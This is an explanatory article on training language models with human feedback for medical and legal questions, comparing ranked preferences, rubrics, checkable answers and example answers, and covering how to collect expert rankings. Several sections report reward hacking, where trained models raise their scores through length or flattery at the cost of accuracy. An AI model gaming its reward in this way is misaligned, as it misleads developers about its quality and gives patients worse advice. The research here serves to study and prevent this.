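# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for specialist question answering, and reward models trained on ranked preferences

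## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is, and what changes when the questions are specialist

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of which of its outputs are better. It is best known for its use in chatbots. A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, first learns from an enormous body of writing. RLHF then trains it to give the kind of answer people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant technique for this, and according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most companies that provide language models rely on it heavily and disclose little about how they use it.

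People ask these systems many questions that only a trained person can answer well. More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about their health, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Researchers developed RLHF on easier tasks, where nearly anyone could tell which of two outputs was better, so developers have to rethink parts of it for medicine or law.

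### The pipeline, followed through one question

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The sound answer is that taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding, and that the patient should ask a pharmacist or doctor about a different painkiller. People do use chatbots this way. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a patient for whom ChatGPT reviewed a medication list and planned over-the-counter purchases, and flagged kidney risks and possible interactions.

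Training starts from a *pretrained model*, which has learned only to continue text. It might continue the patient's question with an answer, or equally with another patient's question, which often comes next on a forum page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report a case of this fault in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 produced three more story assignments.

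*Supervised fine-tuning* deals with the worst of this. People write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate those answers. A pharmacist, for example, might answer the question about warfarin. For InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, this stage used about 13,000 prompts. It produces the *answering model*, the language model that RLHF trains further and that will answer users' questions (technical papers call it the policy). Developers also keep a frozen copy of it, the *reference model*, for later use.

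Next, the answering model generates several answers to the warfarin question, and a *rater*, a person who compares or scores answers, puts them in order. Suppose there are four answers. The first advises against ibuprofen, explains the bleeding risk and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. The second gives the pharmacology correctly but in terms that few patients would follow. The third just tells the patient to see a doctor, and the fourth says, warmly and confidently, that ibuprofen is fine if taken with food. An *expert rater*, someone with a qualification in the field of the question, might well rank them in that order. An ordering of three or more answers is a *ranking*. It can be split into *preference pairs*, each with two answers to the same question and a label for the preferred one, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters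 between four and nine answers at a time and used about 33,000 prompts.

Developers use the pairs to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts this model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher score. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how score differences translate into choices. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model too, replacing the final layer with one that outputs a score. They need it because reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to earn a reward, requires far more judgements than people can supply. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model stands in for human raters to save money, and that some human feedback is still necessary to keep it tied to what people want.

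In the reinforcement learning stage, the answering model writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the answering model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody reads these answers during training, and the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used at this stage had no human labels. If the reward model has learned from its raters to favour warm, confident answers, it will give the ibuprofen-with-food answer a high score, and the answering model will learn to write more like it.

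A partial safeguard is the *KL penalty*, which reduces the reward as the answering model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two purposes for it. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind that the reward model saw in training, where its scores are meaningful. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers and repeat the training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem that can arise without new comparisons. When people compared clips of the video game Pong only at the start of training, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

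### Why raters compare answers instead of scoring them

It is hard to get people to score answers out of ten consistently, even though scores seem to carry more information than preferences. Two pharmacists who rank the four warfarin answers identically may still score the best one differently, one giving it a six and the other an eight. Either may also mark more harshly at the end of a long afternoon, but these differences don't change how they rank the answers.

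Christiano and colleagues gave this as their main reason for asking for comparisons. They also tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons than from exact scores, using simulated feedback in place of people. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither method consistently did better on Atari games. Neither set of tasks involved judging text.

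Comparing responses is also easier than writing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that tone, safety and politeness rarely come down to one correct response that somebody could write out for the model to copy. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods which infer a goal from demonstrations struggle to do better than the demonstrator. Stiennon and colleagues observe that the training objective for imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. A one-word error, such as "raises" in place of "lowers", can reverse the meaning of an answer about warfarin.

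Comparisons do throw something away, though. The label on a preference pair is the same whether the losing answer was clumsy or dangerous.

### Where the method came from

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The method infers a goal from statements such as "this behaviour is better than that one". In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to large neural networks. Contractors with no special expertise watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. With 700 choices per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as when they trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons they made themselves.

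Stiennon and colleagues next applied the method to language, gathering 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and raters preferred its summaries to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained by imitation alone, the figure was 43%. InstructGPT then extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers typed. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The name RLHF took hold around this time.

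Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their roughly 40 contractors and themselves. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Later variants such as direct preference optimisation train the answering model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they still depend on human raters' preferences.

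### What changes when the questions are specialist

In all of these projects, the raters could see for themselves which output was better, and the researchers tried to keep it that way. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from forums that the general population can understand. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip any item they lacked the expertise to judge. That rule was sensible for a general assistant, but it tends to remove the comparisons that a medical or legal system needs.

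Few people can tell whether a specialist answer is correct. A lay rater has no particular reason to rank the ibuprofen-with-food answer last, especially since it is the friendliest of the four. Raters can reward the wrong thing even on ordinary material. Stiennon and colleagues mention an earlier project whose summaries pleased the raters but struck the researchers as fairly poor. Using qualified raters does not fully solve the problem, because a qualification covers only some subjects. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out that the reliability of a judgement depends on who gives it and how well that person knows the relevant part of the task, but that the standard algorithms of the time treated all judgements as coming from one source. Ordinary data handling can make this worse, because a majority vote lets two lay raters outvote a pharmacist. *REALM* (2026),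 which proposes a fine-tuning method for annotators of uneven skill, notes that most pipelines for supervised fine-tuning merge labels this way and discard the annotators' identities.

Experts who can judge specialist answers are expensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that a civil rights attorney can now earn $400 an hour for such work. If a lawyer needed five minutes for each comparison, the same 5,000 would take about 417 hours and cost about $167,000. Typical advertised pay is lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put it at $24 to $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance in early December 2026, depending on the platform. OpenAI can afford expert review on a large scale, and its *Improving health intelligence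 in ChatGPT* reports that over 260 physicians reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, or roughly 2,700 per physician. A hospital or law firm that builds its own system will probably have to manage with far fewer.

Specialist answers also tend to rest on documents. Many systems use *retrieval*, in which a search step finds relevant passages, such as parts of a drug label or a statute, and gives them to the model along with the question. The rater then has to read the passages too, and judge both whether the answer is true and whether the passages support it. An answer can be true but unsupported by the passages, or it can faithfully follow a passage that is out of date. Models do not reliably stick to the text they receive. On tasks where the output should have contained only information from the input, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, about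 half as often as GPT-3.

A fluent error can do harm in these fields. Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding large language models for radiology*, name plausible but inaccurate output as a central weakness of language models in medicine. Training on ratings does not necessarily fix this. A Chinese feature on the people who produce training data, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), recalls the industry's worry that chatbots trained this way had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Developers also cannot count on patients to catch the mistakes. In coverage of a Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, the trade site DHInsights notes that patients seeking urgent advice tend to take the final instruction at face value instead of examining the reasoning behind it. Medical Economics reports OpenAI's objection that the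 study used single prompts, although the service is designed for conversation. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* also cautions that the study tested a changing product at one moment. Both points concern how often the service is wrong, rather than what patients do with a wrong answer.

Specialist data are scarce because they are expensive to collect. *ProMedical* (2026) finds that grading criteria written entirely by medical experts remain rare because the work does not scale. It introduces a medical preference dataset of about 50,000 items, by its account the first large one aligned with detailed clinical benchmarks, which appeared four years after InstructGPT. Some developers reserve expert time for uncertain cases. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), a recipe for building a medical model, sends a training example to human annotators mainly when several models disagree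 about it substantially or when their answers leave a key medical fact uncertain. This method will miss any error that all the models share.

Finally, qualified people sometimes disagree for reasons other than error. Two clinicians who both understand the interaction may still rank the warfarin answers differently. One wants the patient, who is in pain tonight, to hear about paracetamol. The other would rather send the patient straight to a pharmacist, because the chatbot has no information about the dose or the state of the patient's liver. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that recent research recognises that such disagreements can reflect legitimate differences in values, and raises the further concern that some recorded choices express no real preference.

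### Checkable questions and open ones

How much these difficulties matter depends on the question. "Does ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding for someone on warfarin?" has one answer, which can be found in a standard reference work, but "What should I do about my back?" has no single answer. Similarly, in law, one can look up the time limit for bringing a contract claim, but whether to settle the claim is a matter of judgement.

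Training can use an answer key where one exists. Software is the clearest case because, as 凤凰网 explains, a machine can test whether code runs, and a model can improve by trial and error against that test. A financial analysis has no such definite test. Developers already treat the two kinds of question differently. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a small general-purpose model, describes RLHF for open-ended questions, while for questions with a known answer the reward model only judges whether the response matches it.

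When a question has a checkable answer, training on preferences can make it unclear whether the model is learning to favor correctness or something else. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The preferred reply named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The label doesn't show whether the rater rewarded the right name or the caution, and a reward model may learn some of each. A similar problem seems to have affected InstructGPT, which hedged at length when asked what a cannonball does to a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

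Most specialist questions mix the two kinds. The physicians who work with OpenAI assess whether a response is accurate, clear, complete, appropriately cautious and useful. A developer can check accuracy, and perhaps part of completeness, against a reference work, but must rely on qualified people to judge how much caution a frightened patient needs or what to leave out.

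## Deciding whether ranked preferences are the right training signal

Ranked preferences are one of several signals that can train a model to answer questions well. A developer can also use example answers, answers that a program can check, or *rubrics*, which are lists of explicit criteria, often weighted, for grading an answer. Each signal requires different work from experts and misses different faults.

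| Signal | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | An expert to write each answer | The model copies the length and form of the examples along with their content |
| Checkable answers | A definite answer and a rule or program that can test for it | Open questions, and right answers reached by bad reasoning |
| Rubrics | Criteria for each question and a grader that applies them correctly | Faults that nobody thought to list |
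| Ranked preferences | Many comparisons by people who can tell which answer is better | Raters may reward length or confidence, and the label gives no reason |

### Example answers

How much a model gains from training on example answers depends on what it can already do. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to imitate reference answers to questions about hospital patients. Google's medical model MedGemma-4B rose from 27.01% to 52.89% on their test. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which could already reason through such cases, fell from 75.32% to 52.36%. Each reference answer named a single next step in the patient's care, so Qwen3-8B learned to write only one line, and its completeness score dropped by almost 41 points. A language model wrote the reference answers, and fuller ones from clinicians might have done less harm.

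### Answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model using automatic checks of its answers in mathematics, code and logic. The model put its final answer to each maths problem in a box so that a rule could compare it with the correct one, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

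A program can also check the answers to some specialist questions, such as a dose calculation or a filing deadline, but not a diagnosis written in free text, because one disease can be phrased in many ways. For rare diseases, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a substitute for this check in *RSIMed*. A language model writes questions and reference answers from retrieved medical passages, a validator rejects any answer that freshly retrieved passages contradict, and a judge model compares the meaning of the answering model's diagnosis with that of the reference. An independent audit rated 84% of the accepted tasks as valid, and despite the faulty ones, the larger of their two models still improved from 33.4% to 51.6% diagnostic accuracy over its whole training.

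An automatic reward can also fail to measure medical quality. In *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) rewarded medical explanations for length, varied vocabulary and punctuation, and the explanations became longer. The researchers acknowledge that their reward does not measure correctness or safety, so advice to take ibuprofen with warfarin could score as well as a warning against it.

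*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that a right-or-wrong reward carries no information about the model's reasoning. Even if the final answer is checked correctly, a model could make two errors that cancel out, arrive at the right dose and receive the full reward.

### DeepSeek-R1: rules for some tasks, reward models for the rest

The model DeepSeek trained with rule-based rewards gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company kept rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and added reward models for everything else.

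The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 compared the two answers in each pair four times, in random order because a model acting as judge may favour whichever answer comes first. Guo and colleagues averaged the four judgements and kept a pair only if the scores differed by more than 1. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset. These steps make the labels more consistent, but they cannot remove an error that DeepSeek-V3 makes every time. If it is wrong about a drug interaction, for example, all four judgements will favour the wrong answer, and the reward model will learn to do the same.

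DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with it risked *reward hacking*, in which the answering model raises its score without giving better answers. The final stage, which mixed all these rewards, brought the largest gains on tests that measure preference. The model's result on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to choose the preferred answer, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its result on the mathematics competition rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

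### Rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric breaks one overall judgement into many small ones. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it covers seven themes and five aspects of quality, with a harder subset of 1,000 conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for it, and a language model checks which ones each answer meets.

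Dai and colleagues give an example from HealthBench Professional, a related set of 525 tasks. A 52-year-old woman has had chest tightness for three hours, and her troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is rising but still within the normal range. Her physician asks how to assess the risk. An answer earns 10 points for recommending a third troponin test and loses 9 for confidently calling the risk low. One model advised discharge and scored −0.90. A ranking could also have put that answer last, but it would not have recorded that the answer failed to recommend the third test.

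Developers now use rubrics as rewards as well as tests. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained the same small model on several signals and scored the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had held back:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge model's overall mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
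| Rubrics by a language model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a language model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added almost eight points, and turning that answer into a rubric added about four more. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a good answer available. A separate rubric for each question worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria, but people or a model must then write thousands of rubrics. The test favours rubric training because it is also scored by rubric.

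### CLR-voyance: a rubric for each hospital patient

Nagar and colleagues applied rubrics to decisions about hospital patients. They took records from MIMIC-IV, a research database of US hospital admissions, and cut each record at a random point. The answering model received only the events before the cut. A second language model received the record of the whole stay and generated a question about the patient's care, a reference answer, and a rubric based partly on what the hospital team did after the cut. The researchers excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the team's actions would be a reasonable guide. Another team might still have treated the same patient differently and just as well.

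Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, with negative weights for unsafe or distracting content. The reward is

$$r = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\text{total weight of the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive weights}}\right)$$

where "clip" turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The project's fallback rubric has five positive criteria: accuracy (+10), supporting evidence (+8), clear language (+7), use of the patient's context (+9) and the requested format (+5). A sixth takes away 6 points for unnecessary or imprecise information. The positive weights add up to 39. An answer that meets every positive criterion except supporting evidence, but also includes something imprecise, gets (10 + 7 + 9 + 5 − 6) / 39, or about 0.64. If an answer has only the right format and is imprecise, its total is −1 and its reward is 0.

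The formula has two side effects that matter for safety. An answer that meets all five positive criteria but also incurs the penalty still gets 33/39, or about 0.85, so many merits can outweigh a serious fault. Every negative total also becomes 0, so a poor answer and a dangerous one get the same score in training if both totals are negative.

The finished model, CLR-voyance-8B, scored 84.91% on 7,927 admissions that it had not trained on, compared with 77.83% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 75.28% for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. Reinforcement learning on the rubrics raised the score by 2.67 points, to 77.95%. The other 6.96 points came from *merging*, in which the developers kept only the largest changes that training had made to the model's weights and added them to the original model. Merging requires no further feedback, but it did not change the overall score of the MedGemma version.

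The comparison with GPT-5 needs some caution. CLR-voyance-8B wrote about 8,300 characters per answer, compared with GPT-5's 3,000, and its biggest lead was on completeness, where a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The same system also writes the rubrics, grades the answers and calculates the score in both the training and the benchmark, and GPT-5 was not trained with it. The HealthBench score, which rose from 0.364 to 0.415, is a more independent sign of progress.

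### What clinicians made of CLR-voyance

Four physicians then compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Two orthopaedic surgeons, working on spine cases, preferred CLR-voyance-8B to GPT-5 85.6% of the time. Two family physicians, working on cases involving obesity, preferred it 48.0% of the time. One surgeon welcomed exhaustive answers because "missing something is medical negligence". One of the family physicians wanted the answer at the start and thought it unwise to send a patient for every possible test.

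Nagar and colleagues also had five language models choose between the same answers, and compared the models' choices with the clinicians' wherever both clinicians in a group agreed. They call the five "preference models", though none was trained on the clinicians' rankings. MedGemma-27B agreed most often with the surgeons (78.4%), and Qwen3-32B with the family physicians (85.7%). GPT-5 agreed least often with both groups (43.2% and 69.2%), and on the spine cases it always chose its own answers over CLR-voyance's.

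For the surgeons, simply picking the longer answer would have beaten all five. They preferred the longer answer in 98.7% of the comparisons on which they agreed, or 88.9% by another count in the same paper. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to predict them almost perfectly from length alone.

There was also disagreement over rubrics. The physicians accepted 89.1% of the machine-written criteria as suitable, and the automatic grader's verdicts matched theirs on 76.7% of individual criteria. Agreement was highest for accuracy and lowest for the quality of communication.

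### Faults that nobody listed

A rubric can only penalise faults its author anticipated. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong grader, then had three leading language models compare its answers with those of the model before this training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for concision.

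The likely cause is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something. HealthBench has a milder imbalance, at 76.1%. It is much easier to list the facts that an answer about warfarin should include than to list every way it might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues showed a correlation but did not test the cause directly, and they used models as judges, not doctors.

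A weak grader makes the problem worse. With a cheaper, weaker grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often the grader had credited a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, such as warning about bleeding without giving the required advice to call a pharmacist.

Rubric training does not always produce longer answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), answers to prompts with detailed instructions became 33% shorter while their rubric scores rose, although the training score started to fall after the third pass through the data. A separate problem is that adding up rubric points can give two answers the same reward when they fail on quite different criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) set out to fix this in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*.

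Rankings could help catch faults that the grading criteria don't list. For example, a pharmacist comparing two whole answers can rank one lower for misleading emphasis, if they notice it.

### Rubrics compared directly with reward models

The most direct comparison comes from law. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) developed rubrics for Chinese legal answers with legal experts and compared them with Skywork, a family of general reward models trained on preference pairs. The rubric recognised the better legal style 79.0% of the time, and the best Skywork model did so 78.5% of the time. The same Skywork model did better on a set of tasks that tested whether answers had the right parties, facts, statutes and decisions, averaging 68.04 to the rubric's 60.27. A second Skywork model scored only 52.5% on style and 57.64 on those tasks, so the choice of reward model mattered at least as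 much as the choice between rubrics and preference-trained models.

Cai and colleagues also combined rubrics with ranked preferences. Their rubrics often gave identical scores to answers of different quality, so they turned the scores that did differ into preference pairs and trained their own reward models on those. These reached 81.75% on style and 66.32 on legal content, better than the rubrics on both. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead uses preference pairs to teach a model to write rubrics.

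When a rubric-based reward and a reward model trained on ranked preferences disagree, it is not obvious which to trust. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compared a rubric-based reward with several neural reward models. For answers from two language models, the rubric scores correlated with the neural models' scores about as strongly as the neural models' scores correlated with one another. For answers from a third, the correlations between rubric and neural scores were only 0.35 to 0.45. According to the paper, closer agreement does not necessarily mean better alignment, because reward models trained on preferences can reward flattery.

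None of this settles whether an hour of an expert's time is better spent ranking answers or writing criteria. The preference pairs in *LexReward* came from rubric scores, and Gunjal and colleagues did not include a preference-trained reward model in their comparisons. Some informal evidence comes from the hospital that uses CLR-voyance. Earlier models there, trained on example notes and then with direct preference optimisation, learned the style of clinical notes but did poorly on the assessment and the plan, which take the most reasoning.

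### Choosing by the kind of question

The evidence supports working from the most definite signal to the least:

1. If a rule, a calculation or a reference work can settle the question, check the answer against it. Add criteria for the reasoning if a right answer reached by a wrong route would be dangerous.
2. If experts can say in advance what a good answer must contain and must avoid, write a rubric for each question. Give real weight to the things to avoid, and regularly have experts compare answers without the rubric, watching for growth in length.
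3. If experts can recognise the better answer but cannot fully say why, collect rankings. This suits matters such as tone, emphasis and caution. It requires raters who can spot a wrong answer, and pairs of similar length.
4. If the model cannot yet produce an answer in the right form, start with example answers, and make them as full as the answers that users should receive.

Developers can combine these signals. The survey of rubrics cites work in which combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone. For the patient on warfarin, a developer could check the interaction against a drug reference, and use a rubric to require the bleeding warning and penalise any suggestion that food makes ibuprofen safe. Pharmacists would then rank only the answers that pass both tests, because people can prefer an unsafe answer.

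## Collecting ranked answers from experts

Once a developer has decided that some questions need rankings, the remaining decisions are mostly about how to use the experts' limited time. It is better to settle these before the experts start ranking, because some information, such as which expert gave each ranking, is very hard to recover later.

### Choosing the questions and the candidate answers

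The safest source of questions is people who really asked them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, with prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. For general and scientific questions, the researchers sampled by topic and complexity so that easy, common questions would not dominate. Specialist questions can be hard to find. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 103,575 queries from general preference datasets, and only 7,034 were medical.

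The next step is to choose which models write the answers. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and always paired answers from two different ones. This variety has theoretical support. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the accuracy of labels depends on both the raters' skill and how much the answers differ in quality. In one worked example, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and the same raters label 84.3% correctly if the variance in quality is ten times larger.

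However, easy pairs, in which one answer is obviously bad, teach the reward model little about choosing between two good answers, which it will have to do late in training. The candidates should also include the answering model's own answers, since the reward model will be scoring those. If the other candidates come from a much stronger model that nearly always wins, the reward model may just learn to recognise that model's writing.

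### Pairs, rankings and ties

A pharmacist who has already looked up the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen can judge a third and fourth answer fairly quickly, so ranking four answers probably takes much less time than comparing them in six separate pairs. But the six pairs derived from a ranking are not independent, so if the pharmacist misreads the best answer and puts it last, three of them are wrong at once. Rankings suit short answers, but comparing two at a time is easier when each answer fills a page.

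It is worth asking experts how strong each preference is. Wang and colleagues used a six-point scale that ran from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer much better, but 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The test was small, with 75 comparisons by ordinary chatbot users, but it suggests that weak preferences deserve less trust.

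Developers disagree about whether to let raters declare ties. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, had to choose a side unless neither answer was valid, but 22% of the samples still averaged out to no preference because the raters disagreed. Raters forced to choose between equally good answers may well choose at random. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that a reward model trained on such choices will inaccurately estimate the strength of preferences. But some raters may use ties to avoid hard decisions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% between raters, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

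A good form would have separate options for "equally good", "both unacceptable" and "outside my field". The raters in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had a single option for "both bad / cannot judge", so a rater who found both answers dangerous would pick the same option as one who didn't know the subject. Without any such option, a pharmacist who sees two answers that dangerously recommend ibuprofen must choose one, and the reward model is trained to score that answer higher.

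### What raters see and what they are told

Raters should not know which model wrote an answer, and the order of the answers should be random. In *Selective Context Preference Optimization*, the raters saw the question, a reference answer and two responses, but no model names or automatic scores. A reference answer makes errors easier to spot, but on an open question it could bias raters towards whichever response resembles it.

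If the system uses retrieval, raters need to see the passages the model received and be free to look elsewhere. The form should ask separately whether the answer is true and whether the passages support it. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to check facts on the web but banned language-model tools, since a rater who consults a chatbot may simply copy the chatbot's ranking.

Experts should get written instructions on which criterion matters most. The raters in *Selective Context Preference Optimization* put correctness first, and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. That rule may be too strict for answers meant for patients, who get little from a correct answer they can't understand.

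The right wording also depends on why the rater's opinion counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes raters who apply the developer's own standards, raters who provide evidence about a fact, and raters who have the authority to decide because they represent the public. "Which answer best fits hospital policy?" calls for the first role, and the developer can train and correct a pharmacist in applying the policy. "Given what you know, is this true?" calls for the second, so the rater's qualifications matter. A representative group of patients should arguably decide how much risk a patient should be free to accept, and a pharmacist has no special standing on that question. The paper recommends collecting these judgements separately, with raters and instructions suited to each.

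Experts need some training in the task too. For *LLMEval-Med* (2025), a medical benchmark, they received a manual and an online session, scored a sample independently, and met to resolve their differences. This clears up misunderstandings, but it could teach people to suppress a real disagreement. Training may also affect how firmly raters state a preference. In the NVIDIA data, raters from one contractor mostly gave firm verdicts, while ratings from another clustered around no preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that either the contractors' training or a difference in question difficulty caused this.

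### How many raters, and what to record about them

With a fixed budget, covering more questions is often better than collecting more opinions on each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this on emotion and dialogue data. Spreading the labels over more items did better in all 15 budget settings, significantly so in 14. The paper cautions that this does not always hold, and nobody can estimate how reliable the labels are if each item has only one label.

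*AlignDiff* (2023), a system for controlling the behaviour of simulated robots, gave each rater different items, so the researchers could not calculate agreement. They had to ask raters to come back, and three agreed to label 100 pairs. A sensible compromise is to use one rater for most questions and at least three for a random sample. Measuring agreement only on hard cases would make the whole dataset look worse than it is.

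Developers should keep every vote, even if they train on a single label. Wang and colleagues collected three to five opinions per item, kept the three that were closest together, and dropped the item if even those were far apart. Their reported agreement of 0.890, where 1 is perfect, is partly a result of this filtering. For *ProMedical*, a senior physician settled disagreements and produced one final label. Such labels don't show which answers were controversial. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models already tend to score pairs that annotators disagreed on as decisively as pairs they agreed on.

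Votes are much more useful with a code that identifies the rater. Suppose pharmacists split evenly between an answer that suggests paracetamol and one that sends the patient straight to a pharmacist. Half of them may always prefer the first answer and half the second, each of them may be inconsistent, or they may all think the answers are equally good and pick at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no one can distinguish these cases using only anonymous forced choices, however many are collected.

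Showing some pairs to the same rater twice helps. Count each choice as +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and work out each rater's average over many repeats. Let τ be the variance of those averages between raters, which runs from 0 to 1. Then

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two different raters disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one rater, asked twice, gives different answers. If two pharmacists disagree 40% of the time, and one pharmacist changes sides 25% of the time, then τ is 0.30. Of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, 15 come from lasting differences between pharmacists. The other 25 come from inconsistency or hidden ties, and a tie option is needed to separate those. The formula assumes that the rater judges the pair afresh, so it is best to wait several days and hide the earlier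 choice. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated raters.

The code should link to facts that might explain a choice. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, gives each reviewer's profession, position, specialty, narrower focus, place of licence and years of practice. The order of the answers, the time taken, the passages shown and the version of the instructions are also worth storing.

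### An early study of what experts choose

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare paragraph-length answers. They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and required at least a bachelor's degree in the field. Thirty-five people took a paid pilot, but only 13 qualified and wanted to continue.

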